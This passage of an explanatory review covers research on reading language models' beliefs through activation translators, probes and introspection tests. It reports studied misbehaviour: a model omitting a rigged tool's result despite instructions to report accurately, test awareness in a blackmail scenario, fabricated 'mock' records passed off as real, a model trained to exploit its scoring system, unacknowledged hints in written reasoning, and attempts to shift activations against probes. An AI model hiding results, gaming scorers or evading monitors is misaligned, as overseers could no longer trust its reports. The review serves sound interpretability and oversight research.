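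The descriptions have already revealed a problem that probably no one would have thought to build a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In the case the researchers examined most closely, descriptions of the model's activations kept mentioning Russian long before it wrote any, as if it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

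### The rigged calculator

In another case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a tool to find the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different result, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's output or decided to hide it. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then returned to that answer. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't been planning to deceive anyone.

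They checked this with an attribution graph, a method that estimates how much each of a model's internal features contributes to its output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model was reading the problem. It contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result.

The graph is good evidence that the model worked out the answer early. It is weaker evidence that the model noticed the discrepancy and had no plan to deceive, because that interpretation depends mostly on where the word "deception" appeared in the descriptions. The case also can't show whether the translator detects what the model believes or what is true, because the model's answer was correct. A rigged tool that led the model to accept 492 would have been a better test.

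### Does the model think it is being tested?

Companies test how their models behave in invented situations. In one, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. If the model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do otherwise. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and didn't mention suspecting a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

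To measure such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, since describing every token would have been too expensive. Another model judged whether each description showed awareness of being tested, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of 16 tests. On 7 of those 10, no transcript explicitly mentioned suspicion. The blackmail test was the only one where more than 5% of transcripts did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports awareness rates of 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

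These figures are shares of transcripts, not degrees of belief. They also depend on how many tokens are translated in each transcript. If the translator wrongly mentioned a test at one token in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts with 50 translated tokens would count as aware, because 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ is about 0.05. The comparison with ordinary use therefore matters. In 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, the researchers found two false alarms, both in conversations about designing tests.

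The measure can miss awareness too. On the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced suspicion. One reason is that 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to where the model stated its suspicion didn't mention suspicion.

The researchers call the model's actual belief unobservable, so they couldn't check these results against it. Instead, they changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure changed accordingly. Psychologists do much the same when they have Maxi's mother move the chocolate while he is out.

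They did this in three ways. First, they compared tests with real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. Second, they steered the model using the difference between its activations for a prompt announcing a test and for a similar prompt without the announcement. Adding this difference raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness. Third, they rewrote the questions in eleven tests to sound more natural. A chemistry question that began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound" became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

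Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these checks don't show that the model *believes* it is being tested. The results would look the same if its activations only reflected that a prompt was artificial or laid out like an exam. This is a strong objection to the first and third checks. The steering experiment partly avoids it, because the two prompts differed in whether they announced a test. But steering may have put the idea of a test into the activations, and the translator could have translated that idea whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

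Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the exam-like wording but giving the model good evidence that the request is real, for example that a teacher is copying out old exam questions. The model's measured awareness of being tested should then fall if it has a belief about being tested, but not if it is responding only to the wording.

It is easier to say what a model should believe when it has just made something up. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the model Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't do because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it invented a result and didn't admit it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", although the model had presented the records as real. A belief readout needs cases like this, in which the model says something it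 has reason to think is false. However, the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare translators.

### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Because the second model turns text into activations, researchers can also edit a description and see how that affects the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this in a simple setting. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (background instructions) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number.

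The descriptions indicated that the model knew even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions. They then added the difference between the two to the model's activations at a single token, the end of the line of code. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector of the same kind.

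In an earlier experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a model writing a rhyme. This worked about half the time, but it might only have made the model more likely to write "mouse". The reward edit is better evidence because "penalty" isn't an answer to the user's request, and the edit changed a decision that depended on what the model took to be rewarded. Herrmann and Levinstein use their umbrella test to look for this kind of effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result of the reward edit as evidence that the description captured a belief the model used to choose a number.

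Šekrst and Geld think this goes too far. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state that changed could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency to give a certain answer. The vector might even introduce the idea of a penalty where the model had represented no reward. Applying the vector to a prompt without the line of code would help rule this out.

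The model's choice between odd and even depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour on the version of the model available to outside developers. The experiment shows that editing a description can change the model's choice in the expected direction, but it doesn't show how often descriptions identify something the model relies on.

### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

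Translators often make false claims about the text. One description of the rhyming poem included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Another, of a text about Korean history, named a specific historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors were common and did not become rarer during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

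The false claims were usually about the right subject, and claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore reads descriptions for themes and repetition, and uses other methods to check what it finds. But it could test these rules only on claims about the text, which anyone can look up, and not on claims about what the model was thinking.

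On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, so the error may discourage some false claims. But the difference was too unreliable to help decide whether any particular claim was true. False claims also helped the reconstruction more when they were related to the subject. For example, "a Korean king" helps the second model rebuild roughly the right activation even if the text mentions no king.

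Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose a description reads, "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case the second half could be false without worsening the score.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that a high reconstruction score can't guarantee that the words in a description mean what readers take them to mean. For example, the first model could write "penalty" wherever it should have written "reward", and the reverse, and the second model could swap the two words back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead anyone who read them.

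The proof doesn't show that real translators use a hidden code, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions. But Denamganaï tested how much readers could learn from descriptions of activations from two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, an AI judge had to pick out a true summary from versions with one or two altered details. On a scale where 0% is its score with the evidence shuffled and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

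People can read a conversation to find out what it contained. They need translators for what the transcript doesn't show, such as whether a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer. Denamganaï found that a probe could detect this influence from the activations, but the generated descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a reward for statements that another model judged true and a penalty for those it judged false. When they used these throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used them only briefly at the end. Claims that the judge could check against the text became much more accurate. Claims about the target's beliefs, which the judge couldn't check this way, might not have improved.

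### Confidence and blind spots

Oracles give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that they didn't train theirs to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little information. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using models that were hiding words. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number didn't give a useful measure. In one pair of examples, it reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one.

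Asking the same question twenty times worked better. In that pair of examples, the right answer came up in 75% of attempts and the wrong one in 10%. Giving the oracle a list of possible words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them worked better still. But this requires researchers to know the possible answers in advance, which is the limitation of probes that translators were supposed to overcome.

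Training can also stop an oracle from reporting something it has detected. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models hiding a word in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expecting the oracles to become experts on those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on models hiding the same word only 35%. The word was still detectable in the activations of the oracles that failed to name it. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss their word.

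The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example and never helped to answer a question. If so, translators trained on a particular model may be worst at reporting the beliefs that always influence that model.

The translation also depends on the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The output of a translator for a layer near the middle of the network mentioned the scoring system. The output for a later layer didn't, though it included some of the habits that resulted from the training.

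### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A translator is a language model with its own knowledge, so it may attribute to the target something that only the translator knows. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier kind of translator that Karvonen and colleagues later built on. On questions such as which currency a country uses, the translator was right 64% of the time when the target was Llama 3.1. But a copy of Llama that saw only the text did equally well, so the test couldn't show that the translator was learning anything from the target's activations beyond what was in the text.

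Li and colleagues then trained target models on facts about invented people that the translator hadn't seen. At first the facts matched the people's names, so someone with a Japanese name tended to come from Japan. The translator named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer indicated the country, its accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers for these models matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones, which suggests that it was guessing from the names.

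This resembles a false-belief test. The target had now learned something different from what the translator would expect, and the translator reported its own expectation, as a three-year-old says that Maxi will look in the green cupboard. In another experiment, Li and colleagues taught facts about imaginary people to the translator but not to the target. The translator still gave those facts as answers 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but 45% is too high for guessing alone.

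A translator that starts as a copy of its target resembles a person who simulates someone else's mind. Heal and Goldman defended simulation on the grounds that people are alike, and a copy is more like its target than any two people are like each other. The translator should therefore be most accurate where the two models agree. Where they differ, which is often what an auditor wants to know about, it can mistakenly attribute its own information to the target, much as people make egocentric errors by assuming that others know what they know.

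The comparison is limited because Nadia's husband has to work from her behaviour and what he knows of her situation, while a translator receives part of the target's internal state. Natural language autoencoders also learn from something more like a theory, because their first training examples are another model's guesses about what a language model would be thinking. These guesses could add errors unrelated to the translator's own knowledge.

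Newer translators do better on Li's test. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version with shuffled facts about 100 invented people and gave the target model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". Their oracles, which had never seen the facts, answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained translator scored 5% on the open models. The oracles were still wrong most of the time, even though the open models could answer over 80% of such questions when asked directly. But the improvement is hard to explain by the text or the oracles' own knowledge.

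Further evidence comes from models that were hiding a word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes translators trained on four original models and applied, unchanged, to copies that were hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions contained the hidden word at 14% to 27% of tokens. The translator might have guessed the word from the text, since a model hinting at "moon" will write about the night sky. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, partly address this by subtracting the original model's activations from the copy's, which should remove much of what both models take from the text. Translating the difference still revealed the word for most of the models.

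Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to work out, for example, the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. The model usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself, so it had apparently picked up something from the essay that it couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 could work out much more from the essay alone, so the information was available to at least some outside observers.

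These results show that translators can report information that the target has and they lack, but leave open whether translators can tell if the target believes it. A model hiding the word "moon" needn't believe anything about the moon, and a description that mentions a test may reflect a belief, a suspicion or a passing association.

Knowledge that a translator shares with the model it reads can even help an auditor. The version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited its scoring system had learned about the system's flaws from an invented research paper. Anthropic reports that auditing programs with access to a translator found the cause of the model's odd behavior in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for programs without one. None of the programs could see the training data, but the translator had begun as a copy of the model, so it already had some knowledge of the paper.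 The translator is therefore a reasonable guide to what the model had learned, but a less certain one to whether the model was thinking of the paper when it behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in an omelette.

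## Whether language models can report their own beliefs

Probes and translators require access to a model's activations, but anyone can ask a model what it believes. A model will probably say yes if asked whether it believes Canberra is the capital of Australia. It is harder to tell how the model arrived at that answer, and whether it had to examine itself to do so.

### Answering by thinking about Australia

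A model asked whether it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia could answer by the transparent method, working out whether Canberra is the capital and putting "I believe that" in front of its conclusion. It could then report its beliefs correctly, even false ones, without any means of inspecting them.

That may be good enough for someone who only wants to know what the model believes, but they would learn no more than by asking whether Canberra is the capital. The method also fails in the same cases as it does for people. The coding agent that says prices are in ascending order, then writes a program that assumes the opposite, would probably also say that it *believes* they are in ascending order, because it would be answering the same question about the prices again.

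To find out whether models can inspect themselves, researchers therefore ask questions that a model can't answer by considering the world. For example, they ask how much weight it gave to price when it chose a hotel, or whether somebody has tampered with its activations. These questions test introspection better, but few of them are about beliefs.

### What would count as introspection

Researchers disagree about what a model has to do to pass. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state:

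- The description is accurate.
- It depends on the state, so it would change if the state did. A model that calls itself a neural network only because its training taught it to say so is accurate but fails this criterion.
- This dependence doesn't run through the model's own output. A model might read back its odd replies and work out that someone has interfered with it, but any reader could do that.
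- The model registers that it is in the state before it says so. If researchers stimulate the activations that make a model say "love", it may write "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" has become the likeliest next word.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, has only indirect evidence that any model meets the last criterion.

Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues count a model as introspecting only if its reports are more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model generally gave a high temperature when it had to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The model that wrote the sentence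 was no more accurate than a different model that inferred the temperature from the same prompt and sentence.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that a model needs information an outsider can't get from the input, but they also require second-order computation, where the report comes from a state that represents something about another of the model's states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow unusually large. The rule could be very reliable, and nobody who saw only the model's text could do as well, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself, just as a smoke alarm doesn't. They apply this condition to the claim that models have something like an inner sense. They accept that a model could more easily know itself by the transparent method, or by interpreting itself, as Carruthers thinks people do.

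When reading out beliefs, a report's reliability matters more than how it is produced. But knowing one's own beliefs better than outsiders do means less for a model than for a person. No one else can hear a person's inner speech, whereas researchers can read all of a model's activations. A model therefore has privileged access only compared with observers who see just its text.

### Reports about choices

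Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, it might predict whether, if asked to name a city, it would choose one that begins with a vowel. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour did.

The model may have done this by working out which city it would name and looking at the first letter, as Binder and colleagues acknowledged. This method would give the model an advantage over outsiders, but it is close to the transparent method, since the model answers the original question and reports something about its answer. We could learn as much by asking it to name a city.

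Plunkett and colleagues asked models about the weights behind their choices, which a model can't find out by making one more choice. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. The task resembled the one in which people chose between homes. The researchers invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between things of one kind, such as flats or holidays. They gave each character five random weights, between −100 and 100, for attributes such as size or price. They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 5,000 examples of the characters' choices without showing them the weights. Because the weights were random, a character might prefer cramped and expensive flats, which a model couldn't guess from common sense.

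In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they had weighted each attribute. These reports had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters that weren't in those examples, which is in the range that people achieved for homes and films. The correlations also rose for preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other.

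Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves. Someone can know that she is fussy about noise because she remembers it, without observing herself as she chooses a flat. Such knowledge can be accurate, but it can also go out of date. If later training changed a model's choices but not the stored description, its reports would be wrong but sound the same as before.

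Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a way to tell whether reports and choices have a common cause. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the same kind of task. Early in training, its choices fitted the intended weights well (0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, the fit between choices and weights rose to 0.92 and the match between reports and choices to 0.83, although the model was never trained to report. Over the same period, the information about preferences moved to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model's existing machinery for putting things into words could use this information only once it was in those earlier layers.

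They then trained 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. So accurate reports seem to come partly from the machinery that makes the choices, which is hard to explain if the models were only reciting a separate description. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's reports are untrustworthy. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but their reports tended to be the opposite of their choices, which nobody has explained.

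Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald studied something closer to belief in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model that has learned English grammar should give "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table". Researchers can also ask the model directly which sentences are grammatical. If a model can consult its own knowledge, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit another model's, but *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that they didn't.

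This failure is surprising, because even the transparent method should reproduce mistakes peculiar to a model. Perhaps the models' answers drew on what people write about grammar, while their probabilities drew on how people use it. Or the probabilities may be a poor measure of what a model considers grammatical, since they also depend on how common the words are. The models were also fairly small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review covering both such failures and the successes, concludes that models can have privileged access for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

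### Thoughts that researchers put there

Lindsey wanted a case in which the experimenter knows exactly what is in the model's activations and the text gives no clue to it. The solution was concept injection, a form of steering:

1. Record the model's activations for a text in capital letters, and subtract its activations for a control text. The difference is a vector for "all caps".
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and will do so on some trials.
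3. On those trials, add the vector to the model's activations at one layer.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

In this example, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting. Before writing anything about loudness, it said that it had detected a thought, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 both noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Other Claude models did so less often or not at all. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may invent other details, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

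In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. People in the choice-blindness experiments often defended choices they hadn't made, whereas the model did so only when its earlier activations had also been altered. Lindsey concludes that the model consults those activations to judge whether it intended the word. But it might only be detecting whether the word was unexpected.

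*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, from the Qwen and Llama families. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 trials without one. When there was an injection, Qwen reported it in 4% to 54% of its usable answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If Qwen had partly recognised the concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them, but Lederman and Mahowald found no sign that they were.

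Even the correct answers may not have come from recognising the concept. Steering a model towards volcanoes makes it more likely to mention volcanoes, whether or not it can detect anything about its own state. Two results suggest that steering produced Qwen's correct answers in this way. Its wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into its reply, while its correct ones came later, up to 43 words in. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at later layers.

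Injections also made Qwen agree with false statements. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the whole effect at that setting. At many other layers, though, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

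If Lederman and Mahowald are right, these models can report that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Such a report could warn a user that someone was steering the model, but it couldn't serve as a readout of belief, which has to specify what the model believes. Claude may be better at naming what it detects, since Lindsey counted only trials in which the model both detected something and named it correctly. But if continued steering can put the right word into a reply, counting correct names doesn't settle whether Claude is better.

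### Tampering with the prompt instead

Every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or injected, so "someone has altered my activations" and "something odd is going on" were true on exactly the same trials, and a model could succeed by detecting either. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they changed the prompt without intervening on the model's activations. The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with, for example, sushi, and that everything it wanted to say somehow related to sushi.

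Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done well on Lindsey's version, with very few false alarms on normal trials. Yet both often reported an injected thought when the prompt had changed but no thought had been injected. This result is weaker than it looks, because the models could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", and a model that has just read that it is obsessed with sushi has some reason not to answer "nothing".

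Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than chance and tended to answer that its activations had been manipulated. Most of Qwen's answers were that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, couldn't distinguish manipulated text from manipulated activations either. Singh and colleagues tried other wordings, but no model passed both versions of the test with any one wording.

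These results count more against the claim that the models detect *injections* than against the claim that they know something about their own states. Someone with a tune in their head may know which tune it is without knowing whether they heard it on the radio that morning. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor might not be able to identify where a state came from. They conclude only that success in Lindsey's test doesn't show that the models have introspection, and they leave open whether the models do. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used.

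Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an oddity can be introspective. On Lindsey's criteria, the model has introspective access if the change is internal, the report depends on it, and the report isn't just a direct translation of it into words. The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection. But Zou and colleagues also examined how models produce such reports, which is the kind of evidence Singh and colleagues had asked for.

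They injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or nowhere, and the model had to name the token or answer "none". Averaged over several ways of labelling the tokens, three models found the right one 44% to 66% of the time, where guessing among the ten would give 10%. The researchers then looked at attention heads, the separate units in each layer that carry information from one token to another. By copying the outputs of selected heads from one run into another, they found two groups with different effects:

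- 32 "gate" heads in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all the heads in a model, influenced whether it reported a change at all.
- One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped to determine which token it named.

With the gate heads reset to their normal outputs, the models tended to answer "none", even though the router heads still carried the location.

The simplest smoke alarm, one that responds to any disturbance, can't explain these results. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors disturbed the activations just as much, but the models located them less often than chance. The separation between reporting a change and locating it also fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that a model can detect an injection without identifying it. That separation doesn't establish that any head represents the model's own state *as* its own state, which is what Singh and colleagues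 mean by second-order computation.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, asked how hard it is to locate an injection. As a model read nine sentences, they altered its activations on one of them, using an injection four times the size of its typical activations. They also trained a simple probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations. Early in the training of OLMo 3 32B, an open model, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. The released model was right 89.6% of the time.

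The probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights (37.2%, against 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels). Such a network has no self-knowledge, so an injection evidently leaves a trace simply because of how these networks pass information along, and the model learns to use that trace during training. This doesn't rule out introspection, but it suggests that the task is too easy to show much about a model's access to its beliefs, which may not leave such an obvious trace. The results also depended heavily on the set-up. When the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the trained model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

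### Paris or New York?

Only one of these lines of research involves asking models about anything like their own beliefs. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with false answers, such as "According to Encyclopedia Britannica, the capital of France is New York." They used only questions that the models could answer correctly without the false claim. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

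To measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in a model's activations, the researchers recorded them at each step of the reasoning and at many layers. They inserted each set of activations into a new prompt, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They call the share of continuations that mention a city the dominance of that belief. If 60 of 100 sets of activations produced "Paris" and 15 produced "New York", the dominances would be 0.60 and 0.15, a difference of 0.45 in favour of Paris.

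That was the typical difference for Gemma-3-27B when the prompt contained no false claim. The difference was −0.35 when the prompt simply asserted the false answer, −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 when it came from the encyclopedia. The sign of the difference predicted the final answer 90% of the time.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" more loosely than usual, for whatever concept guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. A person arguing that the capital of France is not New York is thinking about New York without believing it is the capital. The researchers found that the continuations mostly described a city, and rarely asserted or denied that it was the answer. So dominance may measure what a model is focused on rather than what it believes.

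The researchers then tested whether models could report their own dominance scores. They sorted the scores into low, middle and high, labelled 1, 2 and 3, and showed the model 30 questions with their labels, without explaining what the labels meant. The model then had to predict the labels for new questions. Llama and Gemma were right 42% to 54% of the time on factual questions, compared with 33% for guessing. On harder questions about what a pronoun referred to, Llama was barely above chance.

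Singh and colleagues suspected that a model could guess these labels without examining itself. They trained simple probes on nothing but the initial embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", where Rome was the false answer. These embeddings are the same whatever the rest of the prompt says. The probes didn't even have the information that the prompt contained a false claim, but they did at least as well as the models:

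| Score to predict | Model's own accuracy | Probe given two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama, false answer | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, false answer | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suggest that the probes were picking up something simple, such as how common the names are. An outsider could guess that a model would be easier to mislead about the official language of Mistretta, a small town in Sicily, than about the capital of France. If the model's predictions about itself work the same way, they use information that an outsider also has.

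The comparison is slightly uneven, because the probes could learn from up to 450 examples and the models had only 30. It shows that the information was available in the names, but not that the models used it. Still, anyone who claims that the models introspected has to rule out that they used it, which isn't possible with these figures. Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models predicted labels derived from their activations for statements about right and wrong. With labels that still corresponded to a direction in the activations but were no longer related to morality, accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

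Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also have evidence from steering. When they injected activations that encoded the false answer, without changing the text, Gemma predicted a "high" score for that answer 47% of the time, up from 17%. A prediction based only on the text wouldn't have changed. Singh and colleagues answer that a model could be calculating its prediction from the names, in which case adding "New York" to its activations would change the result of that calculation.

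In a later version of the study, injecting the competing answer moved the predicted labels by an average of 0.52 in the expected direction, on the scale from 1 to 3. Injecting an unrelated name at the same strength, as a control, moved them by only 0.09. So the reports depend on *which* idea is in the activations, not just on the activations being disturbed. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues concede that ordinary processing of that idea could produce the same shift without any separate mechanism for monitoring beliefs, and that they chose the injected activations with the same measure that defined the labels.

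Their other evidence for monitoring comes from behaviour. When both answers were strongly present at once, Llama was more likely to follow an instruction about how to resolve conflicts. When told to trust the user, for example, it gave the user's false answer in 53% of high-conflict cases and 39% of low-conflict ones. When the researchers increased the conflict artificially, the answer changed in 10.3% of cases if the instruction favoured the change and in 1.4% if it didn't. These results suggest that conflict affects what the model does but, as with the uncertain infants, they don't show that the model has any thought about the conflict.

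### Could a model disguise its activations?

A model with enough control over its own activations might defeat a probe, as the men in the scanner defeated a classifier. Lindsey found some control of this kind in Claude models. The models were told to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly than when they were told not to think about it.

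Aoki and colleagues made the task harder by not telling the models what to think about. A model had to repeat the same sentence for 50 turns and try to maximise a score between 0 and 100 that it received after each turn. The score came from a probe for whether a sentence was positive, morally acceptable or true, but the model wasn't told this. Since the sentence never changed, the model could raise the score only by changing its activations.

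Four open models showed a statistically significant effect in 45 of 120 comparisons, and every effect was small. For the truth probe, only 8 of 40 comparisons were significant. Readings from the probe for positive sentences drifted upwards even when the scores were random. These models can apparently do little to mislead a probe they have no information about. This is reassuring for anyone who uses probes, but a model with information about what the probe measures might mislead it more.

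### Reasoning in writing

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a running report of what the model believes, and it is also part of how the model reaches its answer, because the model uses what it has written to produce the next words. By Lindsey's criteria, it wouldn't count as introspection if the model learned about its state by reading its own text.

A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the right answer always came first in the prompt's examples, and the models followed this pattern in their answers. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning. Shoppers who chose the stockings on the right similarly did not mention position when they explained their choice, though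 they were explaining it afterwards, while the models were supposedly showing their work.

The belief-conflict study gives some idea of how much the written reasoning leaves out. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues steered Llama towards the answer it hadn't chosen, but forced it to reproduce its original reasoning word for word. The final answer still changed in 19% of cases, so the same reasoning can end in a different answer depending on activations that the reader doesn't see. Predictions based on how often the reasoning mentioned each candidate answer were right 72.8% of the time, compared with 90% for predictions from the activations. Someone who read the reasoning might do better than this crude count.

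Models sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning first, even when told to. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to think and explain before answering questions about what a pronoun referred to, but it answered immediately in about 95% of cases.

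## Whether a model's beliefs guide its answers, and whose beliefs they are

People contradict themselves too, so a single mismatch like the one between the coding agent's answer about the prices and its program shows little. But researchers can ask a model many questions that depend on the same fact and check whether one belief would explain all the answers.

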